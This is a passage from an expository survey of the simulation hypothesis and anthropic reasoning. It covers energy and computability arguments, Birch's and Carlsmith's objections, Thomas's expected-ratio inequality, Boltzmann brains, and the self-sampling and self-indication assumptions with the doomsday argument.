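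The most elaborate proposal uses pairs of entangled photons. One photon hits the screen while its partner, still in flight, carries the information about the first photon's path. The experimenter sees where the first photon landed and then flips a switch to preserve or erase that information. Campbell and colleagues prove that the pattern cannot simply depend on the switch. Suppose it did, so that 70 percent of spots fell in certain strips of the screen when the information was erased and bands appeared, and 50 percent when it was preserved and they did not. The experimenter could then preserve the information exactly when a spot fell in those strips. The chance of a spot landing inside the strips would be 50 percent and outside them 30 percent, but the two must add up to 100 percent, not 80.

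The paper concludes from this that the experiment must expose a discontinuity in the way reality is rendered, an effect of the observer, or a paradox. Ordinary quantum theory gives a simpler account, in which the full set of spots from entangled pairs like these never shows bands, whatever happens to the partners. Bands appear only when the experimenter afterwards sorts the spots by what happened to each partner. The erased pairs then form two sets, and the bands in each set fill the gaps in the other. The paper would count a lack of bands in the opening steps as a discontinuity, but existing physics predicts it.

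A result can support the simulation hypothesis only if some other result would count against it, as with Bostrom's pop-up window, so a test that every outcome would pass is no evidence for the hypothesis.

### The energy cost of a simulated Earth

Other physicists have tried to show that nobody could run a simulation of our world at all. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much energy it would take. He begins with a limit on how much information a region can hold. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

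I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. He then uses a result from thermodynamics, that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. He generously assumes that the computer is as cold as empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

| What is simulated | Finest detail | Information | Minimum energy to encode it | Comparison |
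|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 10^-33 cm | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 9 × 10^101 joules | 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth | 10^-33 cm | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | 2.6 × 10^52 joules | The mass of a star cluster converted to energy |
| The Earth, low resolution | 10^-21 cm | 1.7 × 10^51 bits | 4.3 × 10^28 joules | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

The first two cases include detail down to the Planck length, the scale at which known physics is expected to break down. The resolution in the third is based on neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet. Detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 10^-21 centimetres. Vazza therefore argues that even the Earth's interior must be simulated in at least that much detail.

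An advanced civilization might be able to afford the energy in the third case, but Vazza argues that the simulation would be far too slow. Light crosses 10^-21 centimetres in about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, so each simulated second needs more than 10^31 steps. He considers the fastest computer that known physics allows, a black hole, and finds that it could perform at most about 6 × 10^17 operations per bit per second. One simulated second would therefore take at least 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.3 million years. (The paper gives 14 million years, apparently through an arithmetical slip.)

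This result depends heavily on the length of the time step. Vazza also considers a step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval that anyone has measured in a laboratory. A simulated second then takes between 40 seconds and a few hours, which makes the simulation more than 100 billion times faster. The power needed is still comparable to that of colliding galaxy clusters or a bright quasar.

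The blog post *Vazza Overstates Constraints on Simulation* (2025) argues that these limits apply only to simulators whose physics resembles ours. Vazza accepts this. He generated a million imaginary universes by varying six physical constants, each over 40 orders of magnitude, and found some in which a low-resolution simulation of Earth could run in real time on modest power. He adds that if the simulators' physical laws were entirely different from ours, we could no more work them out than a conscious character in *Pac-Man* could work out gravity. His paper therefore rules out at most simulators in a universe like ours.

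The other reply, from Bostrom, is that simulators need not model everything in full detail. Edge and Brown (2026) take up the dispute with Vazza in a commentary on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, and Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* argues that consistent experiences are enough. The difference in computation is huge. Updating 1.7 × 10^51 bits every 4 × 10^-32 seconds takes about 4 × 10^82 operations for each simulated second, while Bostrom's highest published estimate for the entire mental history of humankind is 10^36 operations.

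Neutrinos do not close this gap, because physicists already simulate neutrino detections on ordinary computers by drawing each event from calculated probabilities, without modelling the whole planet at 10^-21 centimetres. Simulism reports Vazza's reply that the computing required would grow quickly once many people shared a consistent world and did experiments in it. That is possible, but neither Vazza nor Simulism calculates how much it would grow. Simulism cites an estimate that a person processes only about 10 bits per second, but that figure measures the information in a person's behaviour, and the brain may need vastly more computing to produce that behaviour. Vazza (2026) has stood by his paper on social media.

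### Arguments from computability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that a simulated universe is logically impossible, which is a stronger claim than Vazza's. They treat a complete theory of physics as a formal system, meaning a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues think a complete theory must cover those truths too, so they add a "truth predicate", which certifies truths that no algorithm can derive. They hold that nature itself contains this predicate. A simulation runs on algorithms, so it would leave part of nature out.

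The argument wrongly assumes that simulating a universe requires being able to prove every truth about it. Any laptop can run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, because it only has to calculate the next step. Yet no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. Faizal and colleagues cite similar questions in physics, such as whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. The particles may still do only what a computer could calculate, even though no algorithm can answer all of these questions.

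The claim that nature goes beyond algorithms also relies on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who hold that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove. A common objection is that Gödel's theorem shows only that such a statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can derive this conditional statement too. Even if nature contains something non-algorithmic, the simulators might build machines that use it, or run a world that only approximates the full physics.

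The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert uses computability theory to reach a nearly opposite result. He assumes that a computer could calculate how the universe evolves, and that the universe could contain such a computer. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can work with a complete description of itself. Wolpert uses this theorem to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer itself.

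Wolpert's proof answers a purely logical objection to self-simulation, but practical objections remain because computability theory ignores limits on time and memory. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) relies on such limits when it argues that a simulation within a universe must be simpler than the universe itself. Wolpert's proof also doesn't establish how likely we are to be simulated or give physicists anything to look for.

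He also draws on Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that could answer, for every possible program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. Similarly, *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) conjectures that the problem of proving our universe is a simulation is undecidable. Even if the conjecture is right, people could still find strong evidence that they are in a simulation.

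### What a failed test rules out

Each of these tests and refutations combines the simulation hypothesis with an assumption about how the simulation works. If the prediction fails, a believer can give up the assumption and keep the hypothesis. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, and it arises throughout science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that they knew of every large planet. They calculated where another planet would have to be, pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Nobody can check an assumption about the simulators' computer in this way.

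Bayes' rule shows how much a failed test should change our credence. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 10 percent that we live in a simulation. She thinks that 5 percent of simulations would use a grid coarse enough to leave a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays, and that 0.1 percent of unsimulated universes would show the same pattern. If she finds it, the likelihood ratio is 50 and her credence rises to about 85 percent. If she does not, the ratio is about 0.95 and her credence falls only to 9.6 percent, because the coarse grids she has ruled out were a small part of the hypothesis.

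A series of failures would matter more. If ten tests ruled out ten different designs, each accounting for 5 percent of simulations, her credence would fall to about 5 percent. But she has no good basis for assigning each design a 5 percent share. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we are entitled to hold any prior view about what simulators want, or even to assume that somebody is running the simulation, since a computer might have formed by chance in the outer universe.

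Some assumptions about the simulators are flexible enough to fit any result. In the *Scientific American* article *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf suggests deliberately causing the overload that Harris fears, by building simulations within simulations. (Greene has warned against running tests that might end the simulation.) Scharf adds that the simulators might prevent a crash by making it mysteriously impossible for us to build simulated universes, which would itself be a clue. They could hide that clue by feeding us data from other simulations, so that ours only appeared to work. Under these assumptions, a crash, a failure to build simulations and an apparent success would all fit the hypothesis.

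Bostrom suggests that simulators could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an error, which would have a similar effect. If they removed every anomaly, finding none would have a likelihood ratio of 1. This is compatible with Chalmers' view that we could get strong evidence of being in a simulation, because his examples involve simulators who choose to reveal themselves. He writes in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?* that even such evidence would fall short of proof, since we might live in an unsimulated world where wizards are tricking us. He also argues that simulators could fake any proof that we are not in a simulation. The same objection applies to the neutrino detections and measured physical constants on which Vazza's calculation depends.

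## Whether simulation arguments undermine their own evidence

If simulators chose our physical constants, those constants cannot show that we are unsimulated, as Vazza argues, or that simulations are easy to run, as Bostrom argues. Bostrom bases his estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do on the physics and engineering of our world. If we are simulated, the computer that runs us is in another world, where matter may behave differently and computing may be much harder. Anyone who concludes from Bostrom's estimates that they are simulated therefore has less reason to trust those estimates.

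### Birch's three claims

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, states the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Good evidence: science supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
- Impoverished evidence: nothing we know favours being unsimulated over being simulated, so our evidence does not support even the claim that we have two physical hands.
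- Parity of evidence: we know at least as much about what our own bodies are made of as about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs good evidence that posthumans could run many simulations. He also needs us to have little evidence about whether we are simulated ourselves. If we know nothing else that bears on that question, his indifference principle sets our credence that we are simulated equal to the fraction of observers who are, but it doesn't apply otherwise. But if we have good evidence about planet-sized computers, it is hard to deny that we also have good evidence that our own hands are physical, since facts about our hands seem much easier to know.

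Someone who gives up the assumption of impoverished evidence can keep Bostrom's three alternatives, but she can no longer use them to decide how confident to be that she is simulated. She knows that she has physical hands, and a simulated person has none. Chalmers replies that this evidence cannot settle the matter once she knows that most people with her experiences are simulated, and he compares her to someone who may have taken a hallucination drug. But in the drug case, she learns about the drug from an authority she can trust whether or not the cat in front of her is real. Our only information about the number of simulated people comes from a world that may itself be simulated.

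Giving up parity means trusting what science says about computers while doubting that we have hands, which Birch calls selective scepticism. Drawing on work by the philosopher Adam Elga, he finds one situation in which it might be reasonable. Imagine a world containing a physical person and a simulated person whose experiences match exactly. The physical person has learned the true laws of physics, and the simulated person has all the same beliefs. If you knew all this, you could be unsure which of them you are and still trust your beliefs about physics. Bostrom's argument could work without an exact match if simulated people's experiences were as good a guide to the limits of computing as everyone else's. Simulators recreating their own history might well copy their own physics, but Birch sees no reason to assume this, since they might prefer to create worlds with more permissive laws.

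In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers argues that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can too. Birch objects to this kind of reasoning because simulators could convince us that powerful computers are possible without building any inside the simulation. They would only have to simulate the experiences of somebody who reads about such computers. A simulated person can therefore infer that somebody was able to run at least one simulation, but not that anybody could run millions.

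### Arguing from both possibilities

The remaining option is to drop the assumption that our evidence is good. Bostrom and Chalmers both argue that the conclusion survives even if our evidence about computing might be misleading. Bostrom reasons that if we are in a simulation, then simulations are possible and we live in one. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound, and the original argument shows that at least one of his three claims is true. Chalmers thinks that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, because that is the most likely reason it would be misleading. If the evidence is not badly misleading, the original argument applies.

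The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks both replies fail. Bostrom assumes that we are not simulated when he trusts our evidence, and working out what follows from that assumption cannot make us more confident that we are simulated. He also thinks Chalmers overlooks other ways our evidence could mislead us. Scientists may be wrong about how much computing a brain requires, or we might be brains in vats. Chalmers would need a further argument that a simulation is more likely than all of these.

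Birch adds that Bostrom's reply leaves four alternatives, not three. The fourth is that we are simulated even though most people like us are not, for instance because simulators need a computer the size of a galaxy to run a single simulation. He changes Bostrom's DNA analogy to show why this matters. Suppose someone tells you that 60 percent of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch denies that you must be at least 60 percent confident that you are a carrier.

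He is right, but the size of the effect depends on how often carriers hear each percentage. Suppose that every whole percentage from 1 to 100 was equally likely to be the true figure, and that each carrier hears one of these percentages at random. Someone who hears "60 percent" should then be about 56 percent confident of being a carrier, and someone who hears "99 percent" should still be about 98 percent confident. If carriers heard "99 percent" only once in 10,000 times, someone who heard it should be about 34 percent confident. Similarly, we would need to know how often simulated people see evidence that simulations take little computing power. Simulated people may see it often if simulators usually copy their own physics, but we have no information about whether simulators do this.

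### Carlsmith's squid case

Carlsmith uses an imaginary case to distinguish two types of simulation argument. Scientists have established that humans are the only intelligent species in a finite universe, and humanity is on course to run an enormous number of simulations. The world government will allow only simulations of squid-people with tentacle arms. Some of these squid-people will seem to live early in the history of a squid civilization that will one day run its own simulations. Carlsmith asks whether a human who learns all this should suspect that she is simulated.

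In a Type 1 argument, a person starts from her own picture of the world and tries to work out where in it she is. Suppose the picture contains one human planet and, in its future, a huge number of simulated squid planets. She has no tentacles, so she knows she is on the human planet. Carlsmith thinks ordinary ancestor-simulations are similar. Future historians won't know exactly which books are on his shelves, so if nobody in their simulations sees those books, he can work out where he is in his picture by looking at his bookshelf.

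A Type 1 argument works only if the map contains exact duplicates. Suppose a scientist is about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with precisely her present experiences. She cannot tell which of the ten she is, so it is natural for her to be 90 percent confident that she is simulated. But it would be strange if her confidence collapsed on learning that the machine had failed to copy a few random specks of light in her field of vision. Carlsmith therefore looks for a better argument, one that such small differences would not defeat.

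His Type 2 argument compares the prior credences of different possible worlds. Before observing anything, you might consider worlds in which one species simulates nine planets of another species, whose members wrongly expect to simulate a third. Your observations could occur on the simulating planet, in a world where humans simulate squids, or on any one of the nine simulated planets, in a world where another species simulates humans. If you have no reason to favor any of these ten possibilities, you should give each the same prior. Your observations fit all ten equally well, so if the world has this structure, you should be 90 percent confident that you are simulated.

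This reasoning applies to both squids and bookshelves, and it gives a reason for some of the selective scepticism that Birch criticises. But Carlsmith is wary of it, because whether two worlds have a similar structure depends on how we describe them. The description "some observers have some thoughts" fits both an ordinary world and a world of brains in vats, but that is no reason to give the two worlds equal priors.

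He also worries that huge numbers can outweigh any evidence. Suppose humans think it ten times likelier that they would simulate squids than that another species would simulate them, but each simulating planet runs 1,000 simulated ones. The odds that they are simulated are still 100 to 1. Similar reasoning applies to people whose scientists find that simulations are impossibly expensive, whose government has banned them, and whose planet is about to be hit by an asteroid. A vast civilization elsewhere might simulate a trillion trillion worlds that look just like theirs. Unless they consider such a civilization less likely than their apparent situation by a factor of about a trillion trillion, they should conclude that they are probably simulated. Evidence about computing power, which was supposed to distinguish Bostrom's argument from older forms of scepticism, would then hardly matter. Carlsmith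 notes that they can avoid this conclusion by giving the vast civilization an even smaller prior. The rule of equal priors for similar worlds does not prevent this, because the two worlds contain different numbers of observers.

### Thomas's argument from expected ratios

Thomas avoids Birch's problem by using our evidence about computing only on the assumption that we are not simulated. On that assumption, the evidence is about the unsimulated world, as the argument requires. The published 2024 version of his argument starts with a reference class of people in roughly our position, such as those on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.

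Let S mean that you are a simulated member of this class, and U that you are an unsimulated member. The ratio r is the number of simulated members for each unsimulated one. Thomas uses a version of the indifference principle, on which someone who knew only that she was in the class and that the ratio was r should give odds of r to 1 that she is simulated. So, for each possible r,

P(S and ratio = r) = r × P(U and ratio = r)

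By the definition of conditional probability, P(U and ratio = r) equals P(U) × P(ratio = r | U). Substituting this and adding up all the possible values of r gives

P(S) ≥ P(U) × [the sum of r × P(ratio = r | U)]

The two sides may be unequal because you might also be simulated in a world where the class has no unsimulated members, so that no finite ratio exists. The sum in brackets is the expected ratio if you are unsimulated. Dividing by P(U) gives Thomas's inequality:

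P(S) / P(U) ≥ E(ratio | U)

Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 1 percent chance that the ratio is 1,000,000 and a 99 percent chance that it is zero. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, so the odds that you are simulated are at least 10,000 to 1. If the chance of a 1,000,000 ratio were only one in a million, and the ratio were otherwise zero, you would still have at least even odds of being simulated.

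To apply the inequality to a real person, Thomas has to assume that the rest of her evidence makes little difference, which makes it hard to choose the class. For example, she may know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but simulators could save effort by only making it look that way. If the class contains only people whose universe really is like this, it may include few simulated people, which would make the expected ratio low. If it contains everyone whose universe looks like this, her knowledge that hers really is may be extra evidence that she is unsimulated. Thomas tentatively replies that she may not know this, because his inequality shows that the appearances strongly favour her being simulated.

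Carlsmith objected to the 2021 version, and his objection applies equally to the later one. Suppose a woman starts out certain that she is unsimulated, with a 1 percent credence that humanity will run enough simulations to make the ratio 1,000,000. She then accepts that, in a world with that ratio, she is a million times likelier to be simulated than not. She can adjust her credences in at least two ways:

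| Possibility | Before the argument | If she keeps the 1% estimate | If she gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, and humanity never runs simulations | 99% | 0.0099% | about 99% |
| Unsimulated, and humanity runs them | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| Simulated | 0% | 99.99% | 1% |

If she keeps the estimate, as Thomas does, she still thinks that, assuming she is unsimulated, there is a 1 percent chance that humanity will run the simulations. Carlsmith thinks this misses the point of the simulation argument, which is that we are very unlikely to be unsimulated people in a world full of simulations. It is therefore more natural to lower our credence that we are such people than to become almost certain that we are simulated.

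Under his alternative, a woman who gives up the estimate must think that, if she is not simulated, the chance of humanity ever running these simulations is about one in 100 million, however promising the technology looks. Carlsmith admits that this is presumptuous too. Bostrom accepts something similar when he says that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation unless we live in a simulation now. Thomas's inequality holds either way, so the disagreement is about whether ordinary technological forecasts should determine what she believes, supposing she is not simulated. Thomas's argument assumes that they should, but his proof cannot show this.

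### Would discovering simulations make it likelier that we are in one?

Thomas writes that Bostrom and Greene both think you should be confident that you are simulated if you find a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulations of whole worlds. He disagrees, because the discovery raises the odds only if simulated people are more likely to make it than unsimulated people, and he sees no reason why they would be. He also cites Crawford's 2013 point that finding many simulations would hardly make it likely that you live in one of *those* simulations.

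Discovering that your world contains simulations might even be evidence that you are unsimulated, as Peter Lewis argued in 2013. Thomas gives the example of an unsimulated world that creates 100 simulated worlds, each of which creates 100 more. Those last 10,000 worlds create none, so only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds contain simulations. A simulated person therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of living in a world that contains simulations, while an unsimulated person is certain to live in one.

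The discovery can raise or lower the odds that you are simulated, depending on how likely you thought this arrangement was. Suppose that every world has the same population, and that if you are unsimulated, there is a 10 percent chance of this arrangement and a 90 percent chance that nobody ever runs simulations. By Thomas's reasoning, the odds that you are simulated start at 1,010 to 1. Once you find simulations in your world, you must live in either the unsimulated world or one of the 100 worlds it created, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. If you had thought the chance was only one in 10,100, the odds would have started at 1 to 1 and risen to 100 to 1. Bostrom's view is therefore right for someone who thought simulations very unlikely, but not in general.

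In the special case where you create a trillion exact simulated duplicates of yourself, who all have your experience of creating a trillion people, Bostrom thinks you should then be confident that you are one of them. Chalmers notes that this reasoning does not obviously extend to simulated people who differ from their creator. If you press a red button to create a trillion people who experience pressing a green one, you know that you are not one of them. But someone with a green button might have created a trillion people with red buttons, including you. This possibility is much like Carlsmith's squid case.

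### Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability

Cosmologists face a similar problem that doesn't involve simulators. According to some theories, the universe is so large or lasts so long that chance fluctuations produce almost any arrangement of matter, including conscious brains with false memories of a life on Earth, which physicists call Boltzmann brains. Page (2017) explains in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that they could greatly outnumber ordinary observers, because ordinary observers can exist for only a finite part of the universe's history, while Boltzmann brains could keep appearing for far longer. Some of them would have exactly your experiences, so a Type 1 argument applies. If one of these theories is true, you are apparently almost certain to be a Boltzmann brain.

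A Boltzmann brain's memories of physics lessons and telescope images formed by chance, so they are not evidence about the universe. If you believed you were one, you would lose your reason for accepting the theory that led you to believe it. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the physicist Sean Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", meaning they cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving them a prior probability of zero, or very close to it.

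Cognitive instability does not show that a theory is false. The laws of physics determine whether matter forms brains by chance, so a universe could be full of Boltzmann brains even if nobody in it could justifiably think so. Carroll's rule goes further, because giving a theory a prior of zero means treating it as false without any evidence against it.

Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, describes a consequence of this rule. The same reasoning seems to give a near-zero prior to worlds containing vast numbers of deceived simulated people. Suppose humanity builds a system that will create such people if, and only if, somebody starts a nuclear war. If we can rule out in advance that those people will ever exist, we should expect either that every attempt to build the system will mysteriously fail or that building it will prevent nuclear war. It would be very odd if we could learn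 that from a rule about priors.

Elga also shows that some apparent instability disappears under Bayes' rule. Suppose you swallow a pill and then read on the bottle that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you have taken it, you can't trust the label, so you seem to have no reason to think you took it. But even if you don't trust the label, seeming to see the word "Labelscramble" is evidence that you took the drug. Suppose the label is accurate, and people hallucinate the text 90 percent of the time after taking Labelscramble and 1 percent of the time after taking anything else. Someone who took another pill could then see the word only by hallucinating it. If hallucinated text is equally likely to include the word in both cases, the likelihood ratio is at least 90, and a prior credence of 10 percent rises to at least 91 percent.

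If you also suspect that the bottle might be mislabelled, or that the drug might have other effects, you should conclude only that something is wrong. Elga suggests that the cosmological evidence could similarly make you confident that you are either a Boltzmann brain, in a simulation, or badly mistaken about science, without making any one of these very likely. He finds that conclusion almost as unacceptable as the conclusion that you are a Boltzmann brain, and tentatively decides that instability does not solve the problem. The abstract of his published paper, *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), suggests that the threat of instability is an illusion for Boltzmann brains too.

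Evidence counts against these theories only if they make it improbable. Page thinks conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out and finds it disturbing to need a separate rule about instability. Most chance fluctuations would presumably produce confused experiences, so orderly experiences like ours would be rare among observers in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains. Our orderly experiences therefore count against such a universe if we may reason as though we were typical observers, which philosophers dispute. Maggiani (2025) argues instead that the many more fundamental theories compatible with our evidence, and how that evidence bears on them, already dissolve the sceptical problem.

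The hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain also implies a prediction about the next few moments. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a view on which you are a "self state" that both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains represent, rather than being one or the other. On this view, you should expect intense radiation and a world that falls apart if Boltzmann brains are a good guide to what you will experience next, and life on Earth as usual if ordinary observers are. Carlsmith finds it almost impossible to worry that he is a Boltzmann brain, because the prediction that he is about to disintegrate keeps failing. He recognises, though, that some Boltzmann brains would also remember it failing.

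The simulation hypothesis makes no such prediction, since a simulation could run smoothly for a lifetime. It also casts doubt on less of our evidence, because simulated people could know a great deal about their surroundings and one another while knowing almost nothing about the computer that runs them. Birch's objection therefore weakens Bostrom's evidence for the simulation hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is false.

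## Inferring the future from one's own place among observers

Page's case against Boltzmann brains works only if we may reason as though we were typical observers. Philosophers have used the same assumption to estimate how long humanity will last, and they disagree about what it means to be typical.

An observation selection effect occurs when the way people get their evidence limits what they could have observed. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the example of a telephone poll, which cannot reveal the opinions of people without telephones. Our existence limits our evidence in a similar way. Nobody lives on a planet that cannot support life, so finding life on our own planet does not show that most planets have it.

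### Two rules and one coin

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look the same from the inside, and the numbers are on the outside of the doors. You wake up in one of these rooms, knowing all this. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the actual observers in your reference class, which here means everyone the machine creates. Armstrong (2011) explains in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that SSA keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world and applies the random draw only within a world. The coin was fair, so your credence in heads is 50 percent.

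Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from all *possible* observers, which favours worlds with more observers. There are eleven possible observers here, one if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and each has the same chance of existing. Your credence in heads is therefore 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1. That was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1 in 10 chance if it landed tails, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of heads.

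| Credence in heads | On waking | After seeing room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 91% |
| SIA | 9% | 50% |

Both rules give an odd result in this table. Under SIA, merely waking up makes you 91 percent confident that a fair coin landed tails. Under SSA, you end up 91 percent confident of heads, even if the machine always fills room 1 first and tosses the coin afterwards. Neal thinks it ridiculous to be so confident about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

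In *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, an interview with Carroll, Bostrom defends the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with an example from cosmology. Astronomers have measured the background radiation that fills space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a rival theory puts the true average at 3.1 degrees. In a large enough universe, chance fluctuations would lead some observers to measure 2.7 and others 3.1 whichever theory was right, so the fact that someone measured 2.7 would not favor either theory. The measurement supports the first theory only if we assume that we probably see what most observers see.

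### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter devised the doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. Bostrom explains it with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A coin toss decides which urn you draw from, and you draw ball 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the large one, so you should be almost certain that you drew from the small urn.

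Now replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that your own birth rank is about 100 billion. From what you know about wars, asteroids and new technology, you give the smaller total a credence of 5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 19. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the odds become

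1/19 × 1,000 = 1,000/19

and your credence that humanity will end at 200 billion people rises to about 98 percent.

SIA cancels this shift. The larger world has 1,000 times as many people you might be, so before you consider your birth rank, SIA lowers the odds of the smaller total from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Learning your rank then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which returns the probability to 5 percent. The same happened in the coin case, where SIA moved you towards tails when you woke and learning your room number moved you back.

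The size of the shift under SSA depends on how many people you think a long future would contain. If the larger total were 2 trillion instead of 200 trillion, the likelihood ratio would be only 10 and the credence would rise from 5 to 34 percent.

### What each rule costs

SSA needs a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Neal asks whether it should include earlier species of the genus *Homo*, or the other great apes if they turned out to be more intelligent than we thought. If archaeologists discovered that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, our birth ranks would rise, which in Neal's example doubles the odds that our descendants will colonise the galaxy. If those descendants had computers in their brains and we decided they no longer counted as human, the doomsday argument might not apply to them. Neal considers decisions about whom to include ethical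 judgments, if anything, and sees no reason for them to affect what we believe about the future.

Bostrom has explored a narrower class that leaves out people in a very different position from ours, such as those who know that humanity survived the twenty-first century. The many people in a long future would then fall outside the class, so a low birth rank would no longer be surprising. But a class containing only people with exactly your evidence would be too narrow. Everybody in it would have measured 2.7 degrees under both theories of the background radiation, so you would learn nothing from the measurement. Carroll is willing to accept this for universes large enough to contain observers just like him whichever theory is true. Bostrom does not accept it, because he thinks our universe probably is that large and that astronomers still learn about it.

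He also gives an example that makes SSA look worse than the doomsday argument does. Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and sex has a 10 percent chance of leading to a child and then to billions of descendants. If there were going to be 10 billion people, the chance of being one of the first two would be 1 in 5 billion, so under SSA they can be almost certain that Eve will not become pregnant. Adam can use the same reasoning to get food. If he resolves to have children unless a wounded deer limps past the cave, he can be confident that a deer will come.

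Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment is an objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA). Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and another on which it contains a trillion times as many. They need $20,000 for an experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them to save their money, because by SIA the larger universe is a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment gave a result a million times more probable in the smaller universe, the philosopher would still give odds of a million to one on the larger. Armstrong adds that SIA breaks down completely when the expected number of observers is infinite.

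### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal proposes avoiding both rules with a method he calls full non-indexical conditioning. Under this method, you condition on the fact that somebody has all your memories, down to trivial details, but not on the further fact that this person is you.

In the coin case, let ε be the tiny chance that any given person would have exactly your memories. The chance that somebody has them is ε if the coin landed heads and very nearly 10ε if it landed tails, so you should be 91 percent confident of tails, as under SIA. Once your memories include seeing room 1, only one person could have them in either case, so the chance is ε both times and your credence returns to 50 percent. The doomsday argument fails for the same reason, because exactly one person has your birth rank whether humanity ends at 200 billion people or 200 trillion. None of these answers requires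 choosing a reference class.

To show that your own existence can be evidence, Neal describes a sailor who stays with a woman in each of two ports. He tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If the coin gives one, he has the child with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has never read. If you are his child and know only this, you should be two-thirds confident that you have a half-sibling, because your mother was certain to have a child if the coin gave two and had a 50 percent chance if it gave one. Your mother, who has the same information and no doubt about who she is, would reach the same conclusion.

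This is a convincing answer, but the mothers of the sailor's two possible children both exist however the coin lands. There is no comparable group of people who exist regardless of the universe's size. Neal accepts a similar limit. He thinks SIA's preference for more observers may well be justified when two theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in how many of its planets have observers. If they differ about the size of the universe, he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion.

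Neal's method also assumes that nobody else has exactly your memories. He estimates that a universe would have to be about 10^30,000,000,000 times larger than the part we can see before such a duplicate became likely, but simulators could make one much more easily. If a scientist creates nine exact copies of you, somebody has your memories whether you are the original or a copy, so the method gives no probability that you are one of the copies.

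In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) started from Neal's paper but ended up disagreeing with it, objecting that his method is as presumptuous as SIA. Suppose a woman has spent her whole life in a jail cell, and her prior for the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. From her own existence alone, Neal's method would make her 99.9 percent confident that the chance is above 1 in 1,000.

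They therefore add a second factor, the chance that you would be the one selected from all the observers who exist:

P(you exist and are selected) = P(you exist) × P(you are selected, given that you exist)

In a universe with M observers, the chance that somebody has your memories is Mε and the chance of being selected is 1/M, so the product is ε. The number of observers cancels, and the presumptuous philosopher has no reason to favor the universe with more of them. But the doomsday argument returns. The chance that somebody has your memories and your birth rank is ε for any total N large enough to include that rank, and the chance of being selected is 1/N, so the odds again shift toward the smaller total by a factor of 1,000.

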